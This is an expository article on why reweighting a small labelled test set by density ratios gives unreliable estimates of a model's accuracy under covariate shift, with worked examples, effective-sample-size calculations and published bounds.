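# Why reweighting a small test set by density ratios is a weak way to evaluate models under distribution shift

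## Estimating performance in a new setting by reweighting old test cases

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model was tested on and the data it is used on. If the new setting has a different mix of cases, and the model handles some kinds of case better than others, its accuracy there will usually differ from its test accuracy. The surest way to measure accuracy there is to label a sample from the new setting and test again, but those labels may be slow, expensive or impossible to get. Importance weighting is a common alternative that reuses the old labelled cases and weights each one by how much more or less common such cases are in the new setting.

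An evaluator wants to estimate a fixed model's accuracy, or its average loss, on the target distribution, which is the one on which the model will run. The evaluator has labelled test cases from another distribution, the source, and either an unlabelled sample from the target or just a description of it ("half the pictures will be night scenes"). *MANDOLINE* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2022) sets up the problem in this form for image and text classifiers.

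The same problem arises in medicine. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes a healthcare system that wants to use a risk model on its own patients, when the model was built on data from a cohort study or a trial. Administrative databases may contain those patients' characteristics but not their outcomes, for instance because establishing an outcome takes a specialised assessment. Companies that monitor deployed models have a similar problem because outcomes can arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) points out that loan defaults come to light months after the lending decision, and fraud sometimes only with a later chargeback.

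No method can estimate performance in the target without some assumption about how source and target differ, because the target's labels could otherwise be anything. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes the task as ill-posed for this reason. Importance weighting assumes covariate shift, which means that the inputs follow different distributions in source and target, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Accuracy can still change a good deal. For example, if a model makes more mistakes on older patients and the target patients are older, its error rate will rise even though the relation between age and disease is the same everywhere. Steingrimsson and colleagues call a covariate a "prediction error modifier" if the model's error varies with it, as it does with age here.

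### The reweighting identity and its two conditions

Write s(x) for the probability of an input x in the source and t(x) for its probability in the target. The density ratio w(x) = t(x)/s(x) is the weight of a test case with input x, so a kind of input that is twice as common in the target gets a weight of 2. Let a(x) be the chance that the model gets input x right. Score each source case 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and multiply the score by the weight. The expected value is then

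Σ s(x) · [t(x)/s(x)] · a(x)

= Σ t(x) · a(x) = accuracy on the target.

The source probabilities cancel and leave the target average. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Kimura and Hino (2024) work through that version line by line in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*. Any loss computed separately for each case can replace the 0-or-1 score. Steingrimsson and colleagues stress that the source and target must share the same underlying relation between inputs and outcomes, but that the model need not have captured it.

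The derivation requires two conditions. First, the distribution of labels given inputs must be the same in the source and the target, because a(x) comes from source cases and the second line applies it to the target. Second, the source must be able to produce every input that occurs in the target. Otherwise, s(x) is zero for some target inputs and can't be cancelled.

Nobody can check the condition on labels with the data the method uses, because that data has no target labels. An experiment by Leest and colleagues illustrates how large the error can be when the condition fails. They estimated the F1-score (a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall) of a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will stop subscribing, under simulated changes. When they changed the mix of users so that more had low activity, reweighting missed the actual score by 0.01 on average,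 compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. Then they imitated a broken data pipeline by setting the activity features to zero for a random half of the rows. Many of those users were as active as before and no more likely to leave, so a recorded zero no longer implied the same chance of leaving as in the source. Reweighting now missed by 0.16, and the assumption of no change by 0.09. With both changes at once, the errors were 0.11 and 0.06. Either change alone would have shown an analyst a drop in recorded activity, which was not enough to decide whether to reweight.

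For reweighting to work with some measures, the old and new settings must share more than the average outcome at each input. Steingrimsson and colleagues note that mean squared error also depends on how widely outcomes vary around that average.

Support shift occurs when the source lacks some of the target's inputs. Reweighting can't make up for a region with no source cases, a limit that *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) warns about for clinical data sets. Reweighting can fail even when the missing inputs don't affect the model's performance. Chen and colleagues construct an example with two features, one of which is irrelevant to performance but ranges from 0 to 1 in the source and from −1 to 0 in the target. Every source case then has a weight of zero, so the estimate is zero for any model. Weighting on the relevant feature alone would fix this.

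Inputs that are rare in the source, but not absent from it, still satisfy the condition, so the reweighted estimate is unbiased. This means it is correct on average over all possible test sets, but an evaluator has only one, and the estimate from a single small test set can be far off. Suppose one kind of input makes up a thousandth of the source and a tenth of the target, so its weight is 100. About nine in ten test sets of 100 cases will contain no such input, and their estimates will leave out a tenth of the target. Most of the others will contain exactly one, and if the model gets it right, that case alone will add 100 percentage points to the estimate.

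### Two estimates and an effective sample size

For n test cases with weights w₁, …, wₙ and scores c₁, …, cₙ, the importance-weighted estimate is

(w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / n,

and the self-normalised estimate divides the same sum by the total weight:

(w₁c₁ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

The self-normalised version works even if the analyst knows the weights only up to a constant factor, because the factor cancels, and it keeps the estimated accuracy between 0 and 100%. It also introduces a small bias. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) states that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and soon becomes negligible compared with the variance, but may be far from negligible when there are few cases.

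Unequal weights cost precision, and the usual gauge of the cost is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, a set of lectures on simulation, derives it in one step. If the scores are independent with the same variance σ², and the weights are fixed numbers, then the self-normalised estimate has variance σ²/n_eff, the variance of a plain average over n_eff cases. Equal weights give n_eff = n. If one case carries nearly all the weight, n_eff falls towards 1. Since the weights average 1 under the source, n_eff in a large sample is roughly n divided by the average squared weight, known as the second moment of the weights. (Using fewer input dimensions can raise it, as *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) shows.)

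The effective sample size formula is a rule of thumb. Owen questions treating the weights as fixed, because the scores and weights both depend on the same inputs. Elvira and colleagues, who trace the measure to a 1992 technical report by Kong, doubt that it is a reasonable approximation. It never falls below 1, even when the variance of the estimate is infinite. The formula also doesn't use the scores, so a set of weights has the same effective sample size whether the quantity being estimated is easy or nearly impossible to estimate.

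### From household surveys to test sets

Survey statisticians were the first to use this kind of reweighting. In *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, Horvitz and Thompson (1952) considered samples in which some members of a population are more likely to be selected than others. Their estimator of a population total divides each sampled value by that member's probability of selection, so a household with a one-in-fifty chance stands for fifty households. The estimator is unbiased, but *Improved Horvitz-Thompson estimator in survey sampling*, a Statistics Canada article, notes that its variance may be very large when some selection probabilities are very small.

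The term covariate shift goes back to *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000). That paper is about fitting models, not testing them, and it recommends full density-ratio weights only when the form of the model is wrong and the sample is very large. Equal weights are best when the form is right, and for moderate samples the best choice lies somewhere between the two.

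Reweighting often works very well in simulation, where it is called importance sampling, because the people running the simulation choose the source distribution. For example, Owen estimates the chance that a software project of ten tasks, expected to last about 18 days, takes more than 70. The first attempt drew 10,000 simulated projects from a distribution in which every task took four times as long. The effective sample size was 4.9, and one simulated project held 43% of the weight. Owen then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date, drew 200,000 projects, and got an effective sample size of 7,470. An evaluator with an old test set cannot change the source distribution this way, because it was fixed when the data were collected.

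The reweighted estimate is unbiased if the two conditions hold and the weights are correct. It needs very little computing, no target labels and no access to the model's internals. Standard software such as scikit-learn accepts case weights when computing performance measures, so an evaluator who has the weights can compute the estimate in a line of code.

### Day and night

A small example shows most of the difficulty. A test set has 100 images, 95 taken by day and 5 by night, the same proportions as in the source. In the target, half the images will be taken at night. We assume that day images are otherwise alike in the source and target, and that night images are too. The model gets 90 of the day images and 3 of the night images right.

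| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 95 | 5 |
| Share of source | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Share of target | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight | 0.50/0.95 = 0.526 | 0.50/0.05 = 10 |
| Correct | 90 | 3 |
| Correct × weight | 47.4 | 30 |

The weighted sum is 77.4. Dividing by 100 gives an estimate of 77%, compared with an unweighted accuracy of 93%. This is the intended adjustment, since the model is right on 95% of day images and 60% of night images, which comes to 77% in an even mix. But the 60% is based on only five images. One more correct night image would raise the estimate to 87%, and one fewer would lower it to 67%. One more correct day image would raise it by only half a point.

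The two estimates agree here only because the weights happen to add up to exactly 100 (95 × 0.526 + 5 × 10). Another 100 images from the same source might include eight taken at night, which would make the weights add up to 128. A flawless model would then get an importance-weighted accuracy of 128% and a self-normalised accuracy of 100%.

The effective sample size is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. The squared sum is 100² = 10,000, and the sum of squares is 95 × 0.526² + 5 × 10² = 26.3 + 500 = 526.3, so the effective sample size is 19. The five night images contribute 500 of the 526.3.

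The standard error takes one more step. Taking the numbers of day and night images as given, the estimate is half the day accuracy plus half the night accuracy, and its variance is

¼ × (0.947 × 0.053)/95 + ¼ × (0.6 × 0.4)/5 = 0.0001 + 0.0120 = 0.0121.

The square root is 0.11, so the standard error is 11 percentage points. The unweighted accuracy has a standard error of √(0.93 × 0.07/100), or about 2.6 points. Two standard errors either side of the weighted estimate is a range of 55% to 99%, which is too wide to be much help in deciding whether to use the model at night. The 11-point figure is also slightly too low, because it treats the number of night images as fixed. In random sampling that number would vary from one test set to the next, and the standard error would be nearer 12 points for the self-normalised estimate and 16 for the importance-weighted one.

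An effective sample size of 19 also overstates the precision of the estimate. A plain sample of about 14 images from the target would give the same standard error of 11 points (0.774 × 0.226 / 0.0121 = 14.4). The formula for effective sample size assumes that scores vary equally everywhere, but this model's scores vary much more at night, where the weights are large.

If only one image in twenty from the same source is taken at night, the evaluator would need a test set eighteen or nineteen times as large to reduce the weighted estimate's uncertainty to 2.6 points. Adding a little over a hundred night images to the existing day images would achieve the same precision. But collecting and labelling those night images is close to testing on the target, which reweighting was supposed to make unnecessary.

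### Separate ways to fail

The problem in these figures is variance. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) observe in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* that a few large density ratios can substantially inflate the variance of a weighted estimator.

The diagnostics can also mislead. Suppose the model had got all five night images right. The estimate would be 97%, and the effective sample size would still be 19. The standard error, calculated as above, would drop to 1.1 points because the five night results would show no variation. But a model that is right on 60% of night images would get all five right about one time in thirteen.

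The estimates can also be skewed, even when they are unbiased. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, found that with small validation sets, most estimates can fall on the same side of the true value, while a few large errors on the other side keep the average correct.

The day and night example also assumed that the weights were known. In most applications the evaluator has to estimate them from a source sample and an unlabelled target sample, and any error in the weights carries over into the performance estimate. Some evaluators build a new test set by drawing cases from the old one in proportion to their weights, so heavily weighted cases are repeated. Every row in the new set has the same weight, so the formula returns the total number of rows, even if they are all copies of one case.

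## Two normal distributions with a known ratio: how the effective sample size collapses

Reweighting can fail even when every weight is exactly right. Normal distributions make this easy to check, because a short formula gives the weight of every possible input. Suppose a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the source, and mean μ and standard deviation 1 in the target. The weight of a case with value x is then

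w(x) = exp(−(x − μ)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(μx − μ²/2).

The second moment of the weights is the average of w(x)² under the source. For a standard normal x, the average of exp(kx) is exp(k²/2), and putting k = 2μ gives

E[w²] = exp(−μ²) · E[exp(2μx)] = exp(−μ²) · exp(2μ²) = exp(μ²).

In a large sample, the effective sample size is about n divided by the second moment of the weights, or n · exp(−μ²). If the target's mean is half a standard deviation higher, the second moment is exp(0.25) = 1.284, and 500 test cases have an effective sample size of about 389, a loss few evaluators would worry about.

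### Twenty small shifts

Suppose the inputs have d independent features, each shifted by half a standard deviation. An input's density is the product of its features' densities, so its weight is the product of d independent weights, one per feature. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the second moment of the weight is 1.284 to the power d, or exp(dμ²) with μ = 0.5.

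| Features | Second moment | Effective cases out of 500 | Standard error of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 389 | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 12.2 | 41 | 13.5 points |
| 20 | 148 | 3.4 | 49 points |

The last column gives the standard error of the importance-weighted accuracy for a model that is right 80% of the time on every kind of input. Each unweighted score is 0 or 1 and so equals its own square, which means the weighted score has variance 0.8 · E[w²] − 0.8². Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives the standard error. For this model, the unweighted accuracy estimates the same quantity with a standard error of 1.8 points, so weighting only adds noise. With 20 features, an evaluator would need about 58,000 test cases to get back to an effective sample size of 389.

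Each feature's mean differs by only 0.5 standard deviations between the source and the target, but all 20 shifts are in the same direction, so they add up. The sum of a case's 20 features has a standard deviation of √20 = 4.47 in both distributions, with a mean of 0 in the source and 10 in the target, so its means are 2.24 standard deviations apart. Half of the target has a sum above 10, but only 1.3% of the source does. With 500 source cases, the evaluator has to judge half of the target from about six of them.

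The figure of 3.4 is n divided by the true second moment. An evaluator who computes the effective sample size from 500 actual cases will usually get a higher number, because half of the second moment comes from inputs with totals above 20. These make up about four in a million source cases, so a test set of 500 will almost never contain one.

The exponent of 5 assumes that the 20 features are independent. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (Sanz-Alonso and Wang, 2020) gives a formula for the second moment of the density ratio between any two normal distributions, with any correlations. If every pair of features has a correlation of 0.5, the exponent drops to 0.48 and the effective sample size of the 500 cases is about 311, because the shifts are largely redundant. Correlation can also make the exponent much larger. Two features with a correlation of 0.9 that shift by half a standard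 deviation in opposite directions give an exponent of 5, the same as 20 independent features, because inputs with one of the two high and the other low are rare in the source.

*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) derives the same exponential decay for any source and target distributions with independent, identically distributed features, normal or not, unless the two distributions are identical.

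The second moment measures how far the target is from the source because it equals the average weight of a target case. Since w = t/s, averaging w² over the source is the same as averaging w over the target. In the day and night example, half of the target has weight 0.526 and half has weight 10, so the average is 5.26, and 100/5.26 gives the effective sample size of 19. The logarithm of the second moment is the Rényi divergence of order 2, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are identical. Rényi divergences add over independent features, which is equivalent to second moments multiplying.

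### A source that is too narrow

A difference in spread can do more damage than a difference in means. Let both distributions have mean 0, with standard deviation σₛ in the source and σₜ in the target. The second moment is the integral of t(x)²/s(x), and apart from constants the integrand is

exp(−x²/σₜ²) · exp(x²/(2σₛ²)) = exp(−x² · [1/σₜ² − 1/(2σₛ²)]).

The integral is finite only if the bracket is positive, which means 2σₛ² > σₜ², or σₛ > 0.71 σₜ. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) state this condition in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, and it stays the same when the means differ. If r = σₛ/σₜ, the integral is r²/√(2r² − 1). It equals 1 when the spreads are equal, 1.59 at r = 0.75 and 2.70 at r = 0.72, and it goes to infinity as r falls to 0.71.

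Below that ratio the importance-weighted estimate is still unbiased, but its variance is infinite unless the scores vanish far from the centre. The weights in any test set are finite and give a finite standard error, so the evaluator sees no sign of the infinite variance. With several independent features, a single one whose source distribution is too narrow makes the second moment of the joint weight infinite.

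Reweighting works much better when the source is wider than the target. The weight is then largest at the centre, where it equals r, and falls on both sides. If the source is twice as wide, no weight exceeds 2, the second moment is 1.51, and 500 cases give an effective sample size of 331. If it is ten times as wide, the effective sample size drops to about 71, because most source cases fall where the target has almost no density. This loss is large but finite and predictable, whereas a source ten times too narrow gives an infinite second moment. Extra width also reduces the loss caused by a shift in means. In the 20-feature example, making the source 20% wider raises the effective sample size from 3.4 to 13.

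Even when each feature's weight is bounded, the weights multiply across features. If the source has twice the target's standard deviation in each of 20 features, the second moment of the combined weight is about 3,900, so 500 test cases are far too few.

Weights with no upper limit can still have finite variance. Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012) compares two normal distributions with the same variance and means of 0 and 0.05. The distributions are almost indistinguishable, yet the weight grows without limit as x increases. Its second moment is only exp(0.0025), or about 1.0025, because the huge weights belong to values of x that hardly ever occur in either distribution.

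### A few extreme points

Cortes and colleagues describe a source with standard deviation 1 and a target with standard deviation 10, both centred on 0, so the source covers only the middle of the target. The weight of a case at x is 0.1 · exp(0.495x²), which is 0.16 at x = 1 and 43 at x = 3.5. A single case at 3.5 therefore counts as much as roughly 260 cases at 1.

Adding more data doesn't fix this, because the largest weight grows almost as fast as the test set. The most extreme of n standard normal values lies near √(2 ln n), and substituting that into the weight gives a value of order n^0.99. With 500 source cases, the most extreme will typically lie a little over 3 source standard deviations from the mean, and roughly three-quarters of the target distribution lies farther out.

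Cortes and colleagues also consider a target with the same spread as the source but a mean so far away that no case in the sample comes near it. In nearly all test sets, every weight is then negligible. With 500 cases and a shift of five standard deviations, the weights typically average a few hundredths instead of 1, so a model's estimated accuracy and estimated error rate add up to only a few per cent. Dividing by the total weight makes them add up to 100%, but the largest weight typically accounts for more than half of that total weight.

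Cortes and colleagues tested the effect of spread on a simple two-dimensional classification problem. Points inside a circle of radius 1 centred at the origin are positive and all others are negative. The source is an even mixture of two normal distributions centred at (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the target is an even mixture of two centred at (0, 0) and (0, 2). Among lines tangent to the circle, the learner picks the one with the lowest weighted error, using the true weights. The researchers ran the experiment 40 times, with training sets of up to 5,000 points. When the source distributions had 0.3 times the spread of the target distributions, the error on the target was still close to 50% at 5,000 points and varied widely between runs. At a ratio of 0.75, just above the threshold of 0.71, the error fell quickly as the training set grew.

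This experiment concerns training, where a learner compares many lines and keeps the one with the lowest weighted error. This favours lines that happen to fit the few heavily weighted points. An evaluator with one fixed model makes no such choice, so the 50% error doesn't predict how far off an accuracy estimate would be. Evaluation is still noisy, though, because the weighted error of any single line is an importance-weighted estimate for a fixed model, and at a ratio of 0.3 its variance is infinite.

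### Bounds for one model

For a single fixed model whose loss lies between 0 and 1, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

L ≤ L̂ + 2M · ln(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 · E[w²] · ln(1/δ)/n).

Here L is the true average loss on the target, L̂ is the importance-weighted estimate from n cases, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and M is the largest weight any input can have. The term containing M accounts for the risk that a single case has a very large weight, and it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The last term accounts for ordinary sampling noise. It depends on the second moment and shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so it is usually the larger of the two.

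The day and night example has M = 10, E[w²] = 5.26 and n = 100. With δ at 5%, the term for the largest weight is 20 percentage points and the noise term is 56. The estimated error rate was 23%, so the bound guarantees only that the true error rate is no higher than 99%. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take around 3,500 images. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold wherever the model's mistakes fall.

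The bound is useless for the shifted normal distributions because M is infinite. Cortes and colleagues have a second bound that needs only a finite second moment and covers a whole class of models, but its margin shrinks more slowly, in proportion to n^(−3/8). For one fixed model whose loss never exceeds 1, the standard error is at most √(E[w²]/n). With 500 cases, this limit is 5 percentage points for one feature, 16 for ten and 54 for twenty. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same reasoning to justify penalising large second moments when a network learns the weights.

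Their lower bound limits how much a cleverer analysis could improve on this. It applies when the weights are bounded, their variance is at least M²/n, and the set of models includes one that is wrong on every input. There is then a fixed probability, well under 1% but the same for all distributions and sample sizes, that the estimate for at least one model is off by

√((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) or more.

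The weights have mean 1, so their variance is E[w²] − 1. The expression comes from the always-wrong model, whose importance-weighted loss is the average of the weights. This average has expected value 1 and standard error √((E[w²] − 1)/n). The bound is half this standard error, or 10 points in the day and night example.

Self-normalising would fix the estimate for that model, but the self-normalised estimate can be badly wrong for other models. Sanz-Alonso and Wang, adapting an argument that used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, construct such a model by making the scores good wherever the weight is moderate and bad wherever it is very large. In the 20-feature example, a model that is wrong exactly when the features add up to more than 13.4 fails on 22% of the target. Only 0.135% of the source is above that threshold, so about half of all test sets of 500 contain no such inputs, and the model's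 self-normalised accuracy on those test sets is 100%. Sanz-Alonso and Wang also show that the self-normalised estimate's mean squared error is at most 4 · E[w²]/n for scores between −1 and 1, so the error is small when the test set is many times larger than E[w²].

### Shifts in features that don't matter

The second moment grows with every shifted feature, so leaving features out should help. Felipe Maia Polo and Renato Vicente use the same shifted normal distributions in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* and prove that dropping features never lowers the large-sample effective sample size. This is because the weight on the remaining features is an average of the full weights of source cases that agree on those features, and averaging can't raise a mean square. If a model's accuracy in the 20-feature example depended on only one feature,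 weighting on that feature alone would give 389 effective cases instead of 3.4.

The first experiment used simulated data in which the outcome was 100 times the first feature plus a little noise. Decision trees trained with the true weights did worse on the target as the number of features and the size of the shift increased. This happened even with a million training cases, although trees are good at ignoring irrelevant features.

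Maia Polo and Vicente ran a larger experiment on ten public regression datasets with up to 8,000 rows each, adding columns of random noise until there were at least 32 features. They split each dataset into source and target along random directions, adjusting the split until the effective sample size was below 1% of the cases. They then kept the 75 splits per dataset on which a tree trained on the source did worst relative to one trained on the target. With all the features, the true weights gave a higher average error than no weights on nine of the ten datasets, by as much as 124%. When the task was instead to predict whether the outcome was above its median, the true weights did worse than no weights on all ten.

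Selecting features and then learning weights on only those features beat using the true weights on all the features in all 20 comparisons, and beat unweighted training on all the features in 15. However, the experiment did not include unweighted trees trained on the selected features, so some of the gain may come from the selection itself rather than from a larger effective sample size. Maia Polo and Vicente also warn that removing features may discard useful information, and that the probability of each label given the remaining features may no longer be the same in source and target.

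*Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares weights learned on the original features with weights learned on a short summary of them produced by a network. Classifiers were trained on this summary for two simulated and four real datasets, and the results were averaged over ten runs. Compared with no weights, weights learned on the summary raised accuracy on the target by 1.6 to 11.4 points. Weights learned on the original features raised it on three datasets, made no difference on two and lowered it by 3.3 points on the sixth. These results are again about training. The weights were also learned, then flattened to reduce their variance, so the results can't separate the benefit of a smaller second moment from that of an easier estimation problem.

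A theorem in the same paper is more relevant to evaluation because it concerns true weights and a fixed model. Suppose the summary keeps everything in the inputs that bears on the label, and the model uses only the summary. Weighting on all the features then gives the same answer on average as weighting on the summary, but with extra variance wherever inputs with the same summary have different full weights. Jiao and colleagues calculate the effect of irrelevant features that are uniform between 0 and 1 in the source and whose target density rises linearly from 1 − τ to 1 + τ. Each one multiplies the leading term of the excess loss after training by 1 + τ²/3, which is also the second moment of that feature's weight. With τ = 0.9 the factor is 1.27, and 20 features multiply the term by about 119, although no single feature has a weight above 1.9.

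An irrelevant feature that doesn't shift has a density ratio of 1 everywhere, so it doesn't reduce the effective sample size if the weights are known. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, van Dyk and colleagues, 2021) added 10 or 50 columns of noise, with the same distribution in source and target, to data on galaxies. The paper's alternative method, which groups cases that are about equally likely to come from the source, improved relative to importance weighting as the number of columns grew. The noise didn't change the true weights, so it could harm importance weighting only by making the learned weights less accurate.

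## A hundred binary attributes: why the estimate can look reliable when it is not

Suppose each input is a list of 100 independent yes-or-no attributes. In the source each attribute is a yes half the time, and in the target 70% of the time. The number of yeses then behaves like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin (the source) or of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time (the target). Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, use this pair of distributions as a test case. Each yes multiplies an input's weight by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4 and each no by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, so an input with x yeses has weight

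w(x) = 1.4^x · 0.6^(100 − x).

The weight is 0.00016 at 50 yeses, rises above 1 between 60 and 61, and is about 3,700 at 70. It has an upper limit, so its variance is finite.

Chatterjee and Diaconis give every case a score of 1, as if the model were always right. The correct answer is then 1 and the importance-weighted estimate is the average weight, so the error is the difference between the average weight and 1.

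### How many cases are enough

Their sample-size rule uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average log weight of a target case:

D = Σ t(x) · ln w(x).

D is zero only when source and target are identical. The logarithm of the second moment is always at least D, because the weights are averaged before the logarithm is taken, which gives the largest weights more influence.

The theorem says that a sample of about exp(D) cases is both necessary and enough, provided the log weights of target cases cluster around their average. More exactly, let P be a probability over target cases, and let the scores lie between 0 and 1. If n = exp(D + a), with a positive, the average absolute error of the importance-weighted estimate is at most

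exp(−a/4) + 2 · √P(ln w > D + a/2).

If n = exp(D − a), the chance that the average weight gets as high as 1 − δ is at most

exp(−a/2) + P(ln w ≤ D − a/2) / (1 − δ).

One attribute contributes 0.7 · ln 1.4 + 0.3 · ln 0.6 = 0.0823 to the divergence. A hundred contribute 8.23, which gives a sample size of exp(8.23), or about 3,700 cases. The second moment is (0.5 · 1.4² + 0.5 · 0.6²)^100 = 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million. A rule based on the variance would require that many cases just to bring the standard error down to 1.

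The two rules differ because about half of the second moment comes from inputs with 85 or more yeses. These inputs make up 0.04% of the target and occur about once in four trillion source cases. A sample that contains none of them can still give an estimate close to the truth, but the variance is small only when the sample is large enough to be likely to include them.

The figure of 3,700 is only a rough guide. The log weights of target cases have a standard deviation of 3.9, and multiplying or dividing 3,700 by exp(3.9) gives a range from about 80 cases to 180,000. Inputs with 69 or more yeses make up 63% of the target, but a sample of 3,700 has only a 29% chance of containing even one. The theorem's error bound is also loose. With 20 billion cases, it still allows an average error of 0.28, although the true standard error is about 0.01. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find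 the best error bounds.

*Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) gives a simpler reason why so many cases are necessary. No matter how an evaluator weights n cases, the divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights can't exceed ln n, the value when one case has all the weight. For 500 cases the limit is 6.2, but the target's divergence from the source is 8.2 here. Sanz-Alonso also argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but too strict a requirement, because the error can be infinite even when large errors almost never happen. An evaluator can therefore use the second moment as a cautious guide to sample size and the divergence as a rough minimum. The choice doesn't always matter much. Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond exponential tilting*, found that both gave the same growth rates for the sample size in a rare-event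 problem.

Self-normalising the weights doesn't remove the minimum sample size, as Chatterjee and Diaconis prove with the argument that Sanz-Alonso and Wang later adapted. Here, a model that is right only on inputs with at most 68 yeses has a true accuracy of 37%, but the self-normalised estimate is 100% on about 95% of test sets of 500 inputs.

### Error bars from the same cases

Evaluators usually judge an estimate by its standard error, which they compute from the same weighted scores. In the coin example, a typical test set of 500 has an average weight of around 0.2 and a computed standard error of around 0.1, so the true average of 1 is several computed standard errors away. The true standard error is √(2.8 million / 500), or about 75, but nearly all of it comes from inputs that the test set doesn't contain.

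Chatterjee and Diaconis ran the example with up to a million draws. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout, but comparing it with the actual error showed that it falsely signaled convergence. Even at a million draws, the true standard error is about 1.7, which is larger than the quantity being estimated.

They also prove that the problem is general. Suppose an evaluator keeps adding cases until the estimated variance drops below some tolerance ε. For any source and target, and any scores whose mean square is at most 1, there is a sample size at which this happens with probability at least 1 − 4ε. That sample size is never more than

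ε⁻² · 2^(1 + 1/ε³),

a ceiling that depends only on ε. The number of cases needed for an accurate estimate has no such ceiling, because it grows as the target moves away from the source. For some pairs, then, the evaluator will probably stop long before the estimate is any good.

The proof depends on what makes the estimated variance small. For weights wᵢ and scores cᵢ, the estimated variance is at most

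(1/n²) · Σ wᵢ²cᵢ² ≤ (largest weight / n) · (1/n) · Σ wᵢcᵢ².

The last factor averages at most 1, so the estimated variance is small whenever the largest weight in the sample is much smaller than n. The weights have mean 1 under the source, so large weights are rare. At some sample size, the largest weight is therefore likely to be much smaller than n even if the sample misses most of the target distribution.

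The theorem is a proof of principle. At ε = 0.1 its ceiling is about 2 × 10^303 cases, and Chatterjee and Diaconis don't know whether a realistic ceiling exists. They suspect that self-normalised error estimates have the same problem, but they haven't proved it. They also expect it to affect any attempt to estimate the divergence from the weighted sample. A small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for a good estimate.

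### One missed input

The effective sample size does better in the coin example. For a typical test set of 500 it is 3 or 4, which is far above the true figure of 0.0002 (500 divided by the second moment of the weights) but low enough to make an evaluator distrust the estimate. It is low because the sample includes a few inputs with fairly large weights. Without any such inputs, the effective sample size can equal the full size of the test set.

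Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a case of this kind. Suppose the source consists of 10,000 equally likely inputs. The target gives half its probability to one of them and spreads the other half almost evenly over the rest. The heavy input has a weight of about 5,000, and every other input has a weight of 0.5. A test set of 200 misses the heavy input with probability 0.9999^200, or 98%. All its weights are then 0.5, and the effective sample size is

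(200 × 0.5)² / (200 × 0.5²) = 10,000 / 50 = 200.

If the model is wrong on the heavy input and right everywhere else, its accuracy on the target is 50%. In the 98% of test sets without the heavy input, the self-normalised estimate is 100%, with a standard error of zero. In the other 2%, the heavy input has 98% of the total weight and the effective sample size is 1.04.

Such cases can arise in practice when a hospital, device type or language is almost absent from the test data but common in the new setting.

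The average weight does reveal the problem. It should be close to 1, but here it is 0.5 because the test set misses half of the target distribution. Self-normalising hides this by forcing the average to 1, and an evaluator who knows the weights only up to a constant factor can't check the average.

Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that if the source never reaches part of the target, the expected average weight is 1 minus the share of the target it misses. Xu studies neural samplers, networks trained to draw from a given distribution. In one experiment, the target had eight separate clusters in 16 dimensions, and a sampler that reproduced one of them exactly missed 87% of the target. Its effective sample size was still between 98% and nearly 100% of the number of draws. Trained networks that reached two of the eight clusters missed 78–87% of the target and had effective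 sample sizes of 91–97%.

The average weight can be close to 1 even when the estimate is wrong. If the heavy input had 5% of the target probability instead of half, the average weight in a test set that missed it would be 0.95, and ordinary variation in the weights could easily hide that shortfall. A model that failed on that input would then look five points too accurate.

### Other measures computed from the weights

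Elvira and colleagues tested the effective sample size on two normal distributions with equal spread and different means, using 4, 16 and 256 cases to estimate the target's mean. The effective sample size was too high in every test, and the error grew as the means moved apart. When they made the source wider than the target, it was sometimes too low. They suggest multiplying each weight by the absolute value of the case's score before applying the formula, so that the result depends on the quantity being estimated.

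For the error rate in the day and night example, only mistakes have a non-zero score. There were five by day, each with weight 0.526, and two at night, each with weight 10. The modified effective sample size is (2.63 + 20)² / (1.39 + 200) = 2.5, compared with the ordinary figure of 19, so the estimated error rate of 23% is based on the equivalent of two or three mistakes. This correction is useful, but it can't account for mistakes that the test set missed.

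Other versions of the effective sample size replace the sum of squares. *Beyond Effective Sample Size* (2026) describes perplexity, which is based on the entropy of the normalised weights, and the inverse of the largest normalised weight, which is more conservative. Sanz-Alonso recommends the entropy version when the second moment is infinite. All of them depend only on the weights, so each equals 200 when there are 200 equal weights.

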